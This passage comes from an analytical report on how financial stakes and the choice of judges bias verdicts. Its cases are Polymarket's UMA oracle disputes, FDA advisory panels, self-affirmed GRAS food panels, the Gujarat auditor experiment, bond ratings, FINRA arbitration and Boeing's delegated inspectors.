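The March 2025 dispute over a mineral deal is the closest thing to a proven false ruling. A market on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal with the United States before April drew about $7 million in trading. Somebody proposed "Yes" although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement. Another user challenged the proposal, the question went to UMA's voters, and the market settled as "Yes." Liu and colleagues treat the case as a plain failure because public evidence showed that no deal existed and that the market wasn't ready to settle.

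Much of the blame fell on a single token holder. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* describes how the owner of a wallet named BornTooLate.Eth became one of the largest holders of UMA tokens and used them to attack the outcome. Polymarket called the episode an "unprecedented" governance attack, according to the headline of a news report that Liu and colleagues cite. If that account is right, a large holder changed the result. But a false ruling isn't enough by itself to establish a motive. This case could show that a stake in the verdict corrupted the ruling only if a bet on "Yes" were traced to the same person.

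The Trump-Xi ruling of March 2026 is much harder to judge. The question was "Will Trump talk to Xi Jinping in March?" Trump said he had, but China never confirmed it, and nobody outside the two governments can easily establish whether the conversation took place. The answer was "Yes" if the president's word was enough, but "No" was a reasonable ruling if the market required press agreement, as Polymarket announced at the end of the month.

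The two voters with bets on "No" were on the winning side, but they probably didn't decide the vote. "Yes" was far ahead in the betting until Polymarket published its clarification and dozens of voters switched. For people trying to predict the majority, Polymarket's statement was a better clue than one large holder's support for "Yes." The voters may have been right, but they followed Polymarket, which is supposed to leave the decision to them.

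In the third dispute, both sides accepted the facts. The market asked whether MicroStrategy (now called Strategy), which holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. On June 1 the company told American regulators in a filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports that this was its first sale since 2022. Traders who had bet on "Yes" pointed out that the sale came before the deadline, and those who had bet on "No" replied that the public learned of it only afterward.

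Polymarket took the second view. On June 1 it added a note to the market page saying that confirmation from outside the market's timeframe "does not qualify." The UMA vote then upheld "No," as The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports. Versions of the same market with June 30 and December 31 deadlines had already settled as "Yes" without a dispute.

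The company did sell bitcoin by May 31, so "No" is a false answer to the question in the market's title. It is defensible only if the rules also required public confirmation by then. Polymarket stated that requirement in the note it posted after the deadline, so the disagreement is over whether the note explained the existing rules or changed them. One trader argued that the voters had to honor the platform's rules, which is a fair defense if the note was a fair reading of those rules. An analyst quoted by The Defiant accused large holders of exploiting ambiguous wording to "save their own positions," but the article doesn't identify any voter who had a bet on "No," and the accusation remains unproven.

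### What Polymarket and UMA have changed

The main reform so far restricts who can propose an answer. In August 2025 UMA's token holders approved a whitelist of proposers, which began with 37 addresses. These addresses belonged to employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). Other users can ask someone on the list to submit a proposal. Critics said the change centralized the system and that clearer market rules would do more to prevent disputes.

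The whitelist addresses careless and premature proposals, and UMA reported that errors and disputes both fell sharply in the list's first month. UMA still held 354 votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier, probably in large part because Polymarket itself had grown. The list also does nothing about voters with bets on the outcome. It might have stopped the premature "Yes" in the Ukrainian market, but anyone can still dispute a proposal. A large holder could therefore risk little more than two bonds to dispute a correct answer, dispute it again when somebody resubmits it, and force a vote in which he takes part.

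Polymarket has also refunded traders at least once after a vote it disagreed with, announcing that "UMA got this resolution wrong." A refund helps the traders who lost money, but the winners keep what the false ruling paid them. Refunds also depend on Polymarket's willingness to pay, which is less certain in a market with hundreds of millions of dollars of trading than in a small one. The group UMA.rocks removed the voter known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation, but this wouldn't have stopped him from voting on his own, since anyone with UMA tokens can vote.

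Polymarket's newer platform for American customers doesn't use UMA. The company's US business is registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets. Its competitor Kalshi, also registered there, settles disputes itself. Chepkova writes that Polymarket adopted UMA in 2022 partly because leaving rulings to outsiders strengthened its argument that it was a decentralized offshore system beyond the CFTC's reach. If so, the token vote had a legal purpose as well as a technical one, and Polymarket needed it less once it accepted American regulation.

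When a platform's own staff decide the outcome, anonymous voters with bets no longer do, but customers have to trust the company. Kalshi says it tries to avoid disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible event. The veteran trader Domer told Devor that neither company had worked out how to settle markets properly, and that both needed to be much more open about it.

Deeper changes to the international platform, which handles the great majority of Polymarket's trading, have been slow. In 2025 Polymarket and UMA said they were researching a new oracle with EigenLayer, another blockchain project. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has since called the present process "messy" and said improvements were coming. But Risk Labs has paused the governance reforms it promised, according to BitcoinWorld's summary of Bloomberg's analysis. Liu and colleagues, whose paper cites web pages visited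 as late as August 2026, still say that Polymarket settles challenged answers by a vote of UMA token holders.

In July 2026 two investors sued Polymarket over the "No" ruling in the dispute about Strategy's bitcoin, according to the Turkish news site Haberler (*Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı*, 2026). They say the market settled wrongly, since Strategy had disclosed the sale in an official filing. They also allege that Polymarket's method of establishing the truth is open to manipulation (Vigna, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, 2026).

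Polymarket's terms of use say that it "is not responsible for any disputes related to the resolution of any Contracts." That disclaimer is harder to defend in this case because the company told UMA's voters, before they voted, which evidence did not count.

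## Does a financial tie change how experts vote on a panel?

UMA's voters are anonymous, so researchers have to infer which bets belong to which voters. The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are easier to study because their members vote under their own names and declare their financial ties to drug companies. The FDA, which approves drugs for sale in the United States, has about 30 of these committees. Outside experts meet in public, hear from the company seeking approval (the sponsor), and vote on questions such as whether the FDA should approve the drug.

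The votes are advisory, and the FDA makes the final decision, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. But Audrey Zhang, who analyzed 376 votes from 2008 to 2015, told BioWorld that the FDA did what its committee recommended 78% of the time. When the FDA disagrees with its committee, it is usually more favorable to the drug than the committee was, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021.

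A financial tie can be a shareholding, a consulting fee, a research grant or a payment for giving talks. A panel member who owns shares in the sponsor has a stake in the outcome, but one who has already been paid a fee has a stake only if they hope for more work. The FDA excludes some members with ties and lets others take part, so studies of votes cover only the ties it allowed.

### Would the results have been different?

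Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a financial tie. Ties were declared in 28% of appearances, counting each person at each meeting as one appearance. Only 1% of members' appearances led to recusal.

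Many meetings had no vote on a particular drug. Lurie and colleagues took one yes-or-no question from each of the 76 that did and recounted the votes without the members who had financial ties. Such members had taken part in 43 of the votes. Excluding them made the count less favorable to the drug in 31 cases, typically by three votes, and more favorable in eight, and made no difference in four. It never changed whether the overall result was favorable.

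Both halves of this finding are weaker than they look. The margins would have shrunk even if the ties had no effect, because up to half of the votes were unanimously in favor, and removing three members from a 12–0 vote always cuts the margin by three. Removing a few people also couldn't have reversed a unanimous vote, so only the 23 contested votes can test whether ties change results. Even if one contested vote in eight depended on members with ties, a sample of 23 would contain no such case about 5% of the time.

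In February 2005, a committee met to consider the heart risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favor, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting took place soon after the period the study covered, and Lurie and colleagues would have left it out anyway because the FDA classified it as a general meeting.

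They also compared individual votes within each contested meeting. Members with ties to the sponsor were no more likely than their colleagues to favor its drug, though only 11 meetings could be used for this comparison and the estimate is very imprecise. Oddly, members with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely to favor the sponsor's drug. They cast 36 favorable votes, compared with about 30 if they had voted like their colleagues without ties.

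This is the opposite of what a rival's financial interest predicts. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign that a panel member generally favors the industry. If so, the tie reflects what the member already thinks, and recusing that member would remove an opinion from the panel as well as a financial interest.

### Ties to the sponsor alone

Two earlier studies, one of which the FDA commissioned in 2009, found no statistically significant link between ties and votes. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed far more data: 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, from 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She also separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

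Her results are odds ratios. The odds of a favorable vote are the probability that a member votes in favor divided by the probability that he doesn't. If 60% of members without ties vote for a drug, their odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises those odds to about 2.2, which is a probability of 69%. An odds ratio of 5 doesn't mean that someone is five times as likely to vote yes, which would be impossible if 60% of the comparison group already do. The last column of this table applies each ratio to the same 60% baseline, which is illustrative and doesn't come from the study.

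| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Probability of a favorable vote, if 60% without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from 1 if the ties made no difference. The first two results are unlikely to be chance, but the third could easily be. AJMC, a trade publication on managed care, reports that the author, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, has since put the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about ten percentage points, which agrees with the first row.

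Members who owned part of the sponsor or were its paid speakers also tended to vote more favorably, as long as they had no such tie to a competitor. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and a competitor voted less favorably than members with no ties, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a press release from the journal's publisher.

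The main figures don't establish that opposing ties cancel out. The p-values imply that the true odds ratio for members with ties to both sides could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.75, which includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor. A gap as large as the one between the two groups' estimates, 1.16 and 1.49, would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the groups did not really differ. The honoraria result is better evidence that opposing ties matter, but it concerns only one kind of payment.

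### What the comparison can't separate

A company developing a heart drug will probably recruit cardiologists to its advisory board who already think the drug is promising. They may then vote for it because they still think so, and not because of the financial tie. The same problem arises with token voters, who bet on what they believe. It is probably greatest for the largest figure in the table, because companies choose advisory board members for their interest in the company's products. Advisers may also have seen more of the evidence than other panel members, so their votes could be better informed.

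Pham-Kanter's results count somewhat against the idea that a tie merely reflects sympathy with the industry. Someone who works for several drug companies should be at least as sympathetic as someone who works for one, yet members with several ties were, if anything, less favorable to the sponsor. Belief in a particular drug could still explain both the tie and the vote, because companies have reason to prefer paying people who already think well of it.

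There is also no independent record of which votes were correct. An odds ratio above 1 shows that two groups voted differently, but not which group judged better, and the members without ties could be too cautious. The FDA relies on members to report their own ties, so any undeclared ones would blur the comparison further. Lay members can also have indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the agency has paid less attention to representatives who are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund.

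The answer also depends on what counts as a tie. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition. Under a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than ties did. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

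They found a much more consistent pattern among members of the public who address the committees. Speakers with financial ties had between 3 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favorable testimony. These speakers don't vote, and nobody screens them as the FDA screens committee members. Sponsors also help decide who attends. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting. A company that pays for a patient's flight presumably knows what the patient thinks of its drug, so much of this association probably comes from selection.

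Panel members with a financial tie only to the sponsor are probably somewhat more likely to vote in its favor, but nobody has shown how much of the difference the money causes. For most drug votes, the effect was too small to matter. In Pham-Kanter's data, the median share of people at a meeting who reported a tie was about 13%, or two members of a 15-person panel. If each is ten percentage points more likely to vote yes, together they add a fifth of a yes vote on average.

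### A panel with six sellers

A committee with a very different membership met in July 2026 to advise the FDA on compounding, in which pharmacies mix custom medicines for individual patients. It was considering several peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness clinics sell for healing injuries and losing weight. In 2023, the FDA had barred pharmacies from making them because of safety concerns. Earlier versions of the committee, mostly university researchers, had voted against a series of peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026).

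Before the meeting, the office of health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who wanted the restrictions lifted, nominated eight new members. Six of them had sold peptide products, according to New York Times reporting cited in *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments* (Vohnoutka, 2026). The committee first voted on BPC-157 as a treatment for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. The vote passed 8 to 6, with all six sellers in favor. The other two votes in favor came from a compounding pharmacist and a pharmacy business executive.

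Without the six sellers, the proposal would have failed by 2 to 6. Lurie and colleagues looked for this kind of reversal and didn't find it, and the obvious reason for the difference is the number of interested members. The FDA's official roster, *Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee (PCAC) Meeting* (2026), lists 15 people who could vote on BPC-157, so the sellers made up 40% of the panel. One of the 15 abstained, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), which gives the same 8–6 result for a second peptide, KPV.

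The sellers very likely believe that peptides work, and the health department said every member had passed the usual ethics review. But the outcome depended on whom the secretary's office had nominated, whether the votes came from money or conviction. The FDA's scientists had told the committee that nobody had studied the drugs enough to know whether they were safe or effective.

The vote changed nothing by itself, because FDA officials still had to accept or reject the advice, as another law firm, Mintz (2026), pointed out six days later. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, thought the votes made a policy change more likely.

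### Panels that the company chooses

For many food additives, the company concerned chooses everyone who judges whether the additive is safe. In the United States, a company can put a new substance in food without the FDA's approval if qualified experts generally recognize it as safe, a status known as GRAS. The company decides for itself whether its additive qualifies, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA.

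*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined the 451 safety findings that companies chose to report to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. About 22% came from an employee of the manufacturer, 13% from an employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer had selected, and the rest, nearly two-thirds, from an expert panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultants. None came from a standing panel chosen by an independent third party.

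These figures show who judged the additives, but not whether the judgments were biased. A company has no reason to notify the FDA that its additive is unsafe, so all 451 notices were for additives judged safe, and there were no unfavorable judgments to compare them with. The sample also leaves out every finding that companies didn't report to the FDA. Pew Charitable Trusts, whose researchers took part in the study, describes financial conflicts of interest as "ubiquitous" in the system (*Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews*, 2013). That fairly describes the financial stakes, but it doesn't tell us how many unsafe additives were judged safe.

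People who run the panels defend them by pointing to the experts' competence. James Heimbach, who had convened such panels for decades, told KQED that companies return to the same experts because of their "sterling reputations" and "impeccable credentials." In NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, a critic of the study similarly said its authors should be pleased that an eminent toxicologist had served on so many panels.

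This may be a good answer to the charge that the experts are hacks, but it doesn't address how they are selected. A company choosing among equally eminent toxicologists can still prefer one who has been easy to satisfy. An FDA committee usually includes people the sponsor would never have picked, and they argue and vote in public. A skeptic left off a food company's panel has no vote and may never learn that the panel met.

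On August 11, 2026, the FDA proposed to make the notices mandatory, and it is taking comments until December 9, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026). Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) explains that companies could still sell an additive before they sent the notice and while the FDA reviewed it. The firm expects a serious legal challenge. If the rule survives, companies would have to comply 18 months after it took effect, but they would still make the first safety finding themselves, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026). For additives already on the market, they could at first file a short report without the safety data, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). The FDA would learn of many more findings, but companies would still choose who makes them.

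### How many members are interested, and on which side

The drug committees and the food panels differ most in the share of members with a financial tie. A tie may affect one person's vote about equally in both, but on a typical drug committee a large majority have no tie and can outvote those who do. If all 15 members sat on the sponsor's advisory board, and this made each of them 88% likely to vote yes instead of 60%, the sponsor could expect about four extra yes votes, enough to decide many contested questions. A food company that picks its whole panel is closer to this situation, and it can also avoid anyone likely to vote no.

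The other difference is whether the members' interests oppose one another. On a drug committee, one member may consult for the sponsor and another for its rival, and some advocates of including interested parties rely on such members to check each other. There is little evidence that they do. Pham-Kanter's results are consistent with such checking, but in Lurie and colleagues' sample the rivals' consultants tended to favor the sponsor.

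Companies that compete in a market can still have the same interest in a panel's vote. The six peptide sellers may well compete for customers, but all of them stood to gain from the same vote. A food additive manufacturer's competitors might have a reason to question the additive's safety, but the manufacturer is unlikely to give them a seat on the panel.

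## What happens when the judged party picks and pays the judge?

A food company that picks its own safety panel may well get a lenient one, but the leniency is hard to prove without retesting the additives. Pollution is easier to retest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists worked with the pollution regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors at about half of 473 factories. Engineers then remeasured pollution from the same drains and boilers. The results appear in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

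### How the factories bought their audits

From 1996, Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the study had to hire a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported the readings to the plant and the regulator. Companies hire financial auditors, and AI developers hire outside evaluators, in much the same way.

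Each plant chose its own audit firm and negotiated the price, although the rules looked strict in other ways. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for filing a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work would have cost a typical textile factory about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

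The second measurements, or back-checks, confirmed the suspicion. Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

The back-check readings did not cluster below the limit as the auditors' readings did, so the clustering can't be explained by plants cleaning up only as much as the law requires. The back-checks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that many auditors wrote down a safe number instead of measuring. Some of the false reporting was therefore cost-cutting, though overall it favored the client.

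### Four changes made together

The researchers first assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting the plants choose. A reputation for leniency no longer helped an auditor win these clients, and a plant couldn't replace an auditor it disliked.

They also paid the auditors from a central pool, using money raised for the study. The fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor found, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit.

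The third change was the back-check, in which engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this could happen, but in the first year the researchers announced no penalty for being wrong.

In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

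Near the end of that year, engineers did back-checks under both systems. The percentages below are calculated from the study's estimates and cover all the pollutants it compared.

| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-checks within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Changed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance thus fell by about 80% but didn't disappear. For particulates, 39% of auditors' readings under the changed system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

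In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest auditors. Sincere belief, which is usually hard to rule out with token voters and drug advisers, doesn't easily explain this result. A firm that honestly thought its clients were clean would have had no reason to think so only of the clients that paid it.

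But the experiment doesn't show that payment alone made the difference, because every plant in the treated group got all the changes at once. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would have done little by themselves. If auditors get a fixed fee but plants still choose them, auditors can still win clients by being lenient. If a regulator assigns auditors at random but never checks their work, they can skip the sampling and keep the fee, or take a bribe.

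Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped when the bonus began. There was no similar jump at the other plants. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because something else may have changed at the treated plants at the same time.

### Did the factories get cleaner?

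About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the comparison plants. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary around their average. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, but Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

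The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from plants far above the limits, probably because an honest audit gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time. For plants no more than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

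According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, Gujarat's regulator approved assigning auditors at random, fixing their fees and rechecking their work in 2012, and introduced these changes in January 2015. India's national Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) have since adopted part of this approach. They require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. If owners can still choose some auditors, those auditors will have the same reason as before to please them.

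### Who pays for a bond rating

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors used to pay for the ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, but its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) didn't do so until July 1974. During those four years, the two agencies often graded the same bond, with the issuer paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

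Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

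The rise was modest, averaging about a fifth of a rating category. According to Jiang and colleagues' own summary (2011), it cut the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or had weaker credit, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily worse, however. An issuer that hires an agency may tell it things that it wouldn't tell an agency working for investors, and some of this could be good news. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switches and found that issuer-paid ratings became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default. More optimistic issuer-paid ratings also predicted higher future profits.

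Defaults offer a way to check the ratings, so Bonsall's result seriously challenges the claim that payment corrupted them. It doesn't rule out some favoritism, because an agency could learn more about all its clients and still rate the most valuable ones too generously. But together the two studies make it doubtful that issuers' payments made corporate bond ratings less useful in the 1970s.

The case against the rating agencies is stronger for structured debt, in which a bank bundles many loans, such as mortgages, and sells slices of the bundle with different levels of risk. In 2007 and 2008, the agencies downgraded thousands of these securities. A few large issuers brought the agencies repeat business, and each could take it to a competitor.

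Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, measured how much of this business each issuer gave each of the three main agencies. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more than it gave Fitch between 1999 and 2011. Efing and Hau then examined 1,404 pairs, each consisting of a deal and an agency that rated it, controlling for loan quality and differences between issuers. To compare whole deals, they converted the ratings into the extra interest investors usually demanded at each grade.

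Rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. A one-standard-deviation increase in business was associated with a rating that implied less extra interest, a reduction equal to 41% of the average extra interest. The association was stronger during the boom years of 2004 to 2006 and for complicated deals, where outsiders would find it harder to notice a favor.

Some of this association may run the other way, since issuers have a reason to return to an agency that rated them well. In that case the agency need not have raised its rating to please a client, but the issuer would still have found the most generous agency. Similarly, in India, agencies that sell an issuer other services rate it about 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than agencies that don't, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*.

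Commercial pressure can also affect rating criteria. Efing and Hau quote a 2004 S&P memorandum, which the US Justice Department cited in its suit against the company. The memorandum gave client relationship managers a role in discussions of rating criteria. A lenient criterion would benefit an important client on every later deal, even if the analysts applied it honestly.

### Choosing from a random list

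A bond issuer can hire whichever rating agency it likes. American stockbrokers accused of misconduct by a customer have less choice of judge, but they still tend to get friendlier judges than a random draw would give them. Nearly all brokerage contracts send such disputes to arbitration run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator.

FINRA draws a random list of candidates for each seat on an arbitration panel. Under rules that began in 2007, each side could strike up to four of the ten names and ranked the rest. The candidate with the best combined ranking got the case. Arbitrators earn money only from cases they hear, typically $1,200 to $2,900 per case.

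Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 disputes from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others who heard similar cases in the same place and period. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded customers 14 percentage points less of what they claimed, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000.

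For 536 cases, Egan and colleagues also had the original random lists, so they could compare the arbitrators who got each case with those the parties had passed over. Arbitrators who usually gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the case than those who usually gave above-average ones. Because the comparison is between arbitrators listed for the same dispute, weaker cases can't explain the difference.

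Brokerage firms probably have this advantage because they know the arbitrators better. A firm may face many such cases, and some firms reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike, while most customers have little experience of arbitration. Customers who hired lawyers specializing in these disputes got arbitrators whose awards were about eight percentage points higher than the awards of arbitrators chosen by customers without a lawyer. Before 2007, each side could strike as many names as it liked. When FINRA limited the number of strikes, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

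Choosing arbitrators can bias the outcome even if no arbitrator changes his mind. Suppose the ten people on a list would award 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 100% of the claim, for an average of 55%. The firm knows what each would award and strikes the four most generous, which lowers the average to 35%. The customer knows nothing about them and strikes four at random, which on average leaves it at 35%. The firm's rankings would then lower the expected award further.

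If the customer were equally well informed, he would strike the four least generous arbitrators, leaving those who award 50% and 60%, and the average would return to 55%. So letting the parties choose isn't necessarily a mistake. In disputes between unions and employers, where both sides know the arbitrators, earlier researchers found that this kind of selection favors arbitrators with moderate records. A factory choosing its auditor, however, has no opponent who can strike the lenient auditors.

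Arbitrators who want more cases also have a reason to award customers a little less than they think fair, so that firms won't strike them. If many do this, the whole pool shifts toward the industry, and even a well-informed customer can't avoid the bias.

Comparing arbitrators with one another can't reveal such a shift, because all of them may have moved together. Egan and colleagues therefore estimated it with a model in which arbitrators weigh their fees against their sense of a fair award. In the model, choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by about $60,000. The firms' skill at striking names accounts for roughly 60% of that difference, and competition among arbitrators accounts for 40%. This split is less certain than the 50% difference in selection because it depends on how well the model describes arbitrators' motives.

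The model also predicts that doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would have more reason to compete for each appointment. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when they were paid more, but the plants there could no longer choose them.

### When the judge is an employee

An employee who checks his employer's work has more to lose than an outside auditor, because he may lose his job, not just one client, if he displeases the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nevertheless lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its safety work, including analysis of critical systems. The policy is meant to use their specialized knowledge, and the companies are supposed to let them work without interference, according to CBS News. In 2021, Boeing paid a unit of about 1,400 people to do this work.

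The arrangement came under intense scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019. Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Probing Boeing 737 Max Seek Safety Agency’s Employee Survey Records* (2020) reports that the crashes killed 346 people. A poorly designed flight-control system was involved in both. Several later surveys and inquiries found pressure on Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf, but the crashes don't establish that this pressure let the design through.

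In an internal Boeing survey in 2019, 37.1% of respondents feared retaliation if they reported interference. In a later survey that Boeing commissioned, the figure was 24.1%, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. The drop may overstate any improvement, because 29% of the unit didn't answer the later survey, and people who fear retaliation may be especially reluctant to answer questions from their employer.

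The FAA's own survey in 2021 covered only 32 employees, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35% of them, or about 11, raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. One employee told the agency, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it." Even if the FAA chose the 32 at random, the true share of employees with these concerns could have been anywhere from a fifth to a half.

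Other inquiries described how the pressure arose. The FAA alleged that between 2017 and 2019 some members of the unit reported to managers outside its approved structure. It proposed a $1.07 million penalty for this and for undue pressure on the unit, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. An engineer told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass.

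In a 2020 law, Congress ordered an expert review of delegated certification. The reviewers held more than 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations. According to their report, published by the FAA, employees still doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Schedule pressure also continued outside the unit. In a May 2024 Boeing survey, only 47% of respondents agreed that such pressure didn't lead their team to lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

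The surveys are good evidence that the employees had a reason to be lenient and felt it, but none of these figures measures how often an employee approved something he should have rejected. That is much harder to estimate without back-checks like those in Gujarat. In a second case, the FAA alleged that Boeing had pressured members of the unit or interfered with their inspection of a 787 in 2020, but concluded that the unit had still done its job properly.

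The 2020 law required the FAA to approve individual members of the unit and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with their work. The FAA also took back the final inspection and certification of each new 737 MAX in 2019, and of each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this work to Boeing, and the company's employees and FAA inspectors began issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

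That same month, the FAA proposed new fines of about $3.1 million. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had found that the plane didn't comply.

The alternating weeks could provide some of the missing evidence. If planes finished in one week are much like those finished in the next, Boeing's employees and the FAA's inspectors should find problems at about the same rate. A lower rate in Boeing's weeks would suggest leniency, if the company couldn't choose which week each plane was inspected.

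## When have industry self-regulators disciplined their own members?

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) works for a whole industry, unlike Boeing's inspectors, who work for one company. Its members can gain from strictness as well as from leniency. In 2005 the economists Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty published a model of an SRO that aims only to increase its members' profits. They concluded that it would investigate too rarely unless a government regulator was ready to step in.

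### Why members gain from lax policing

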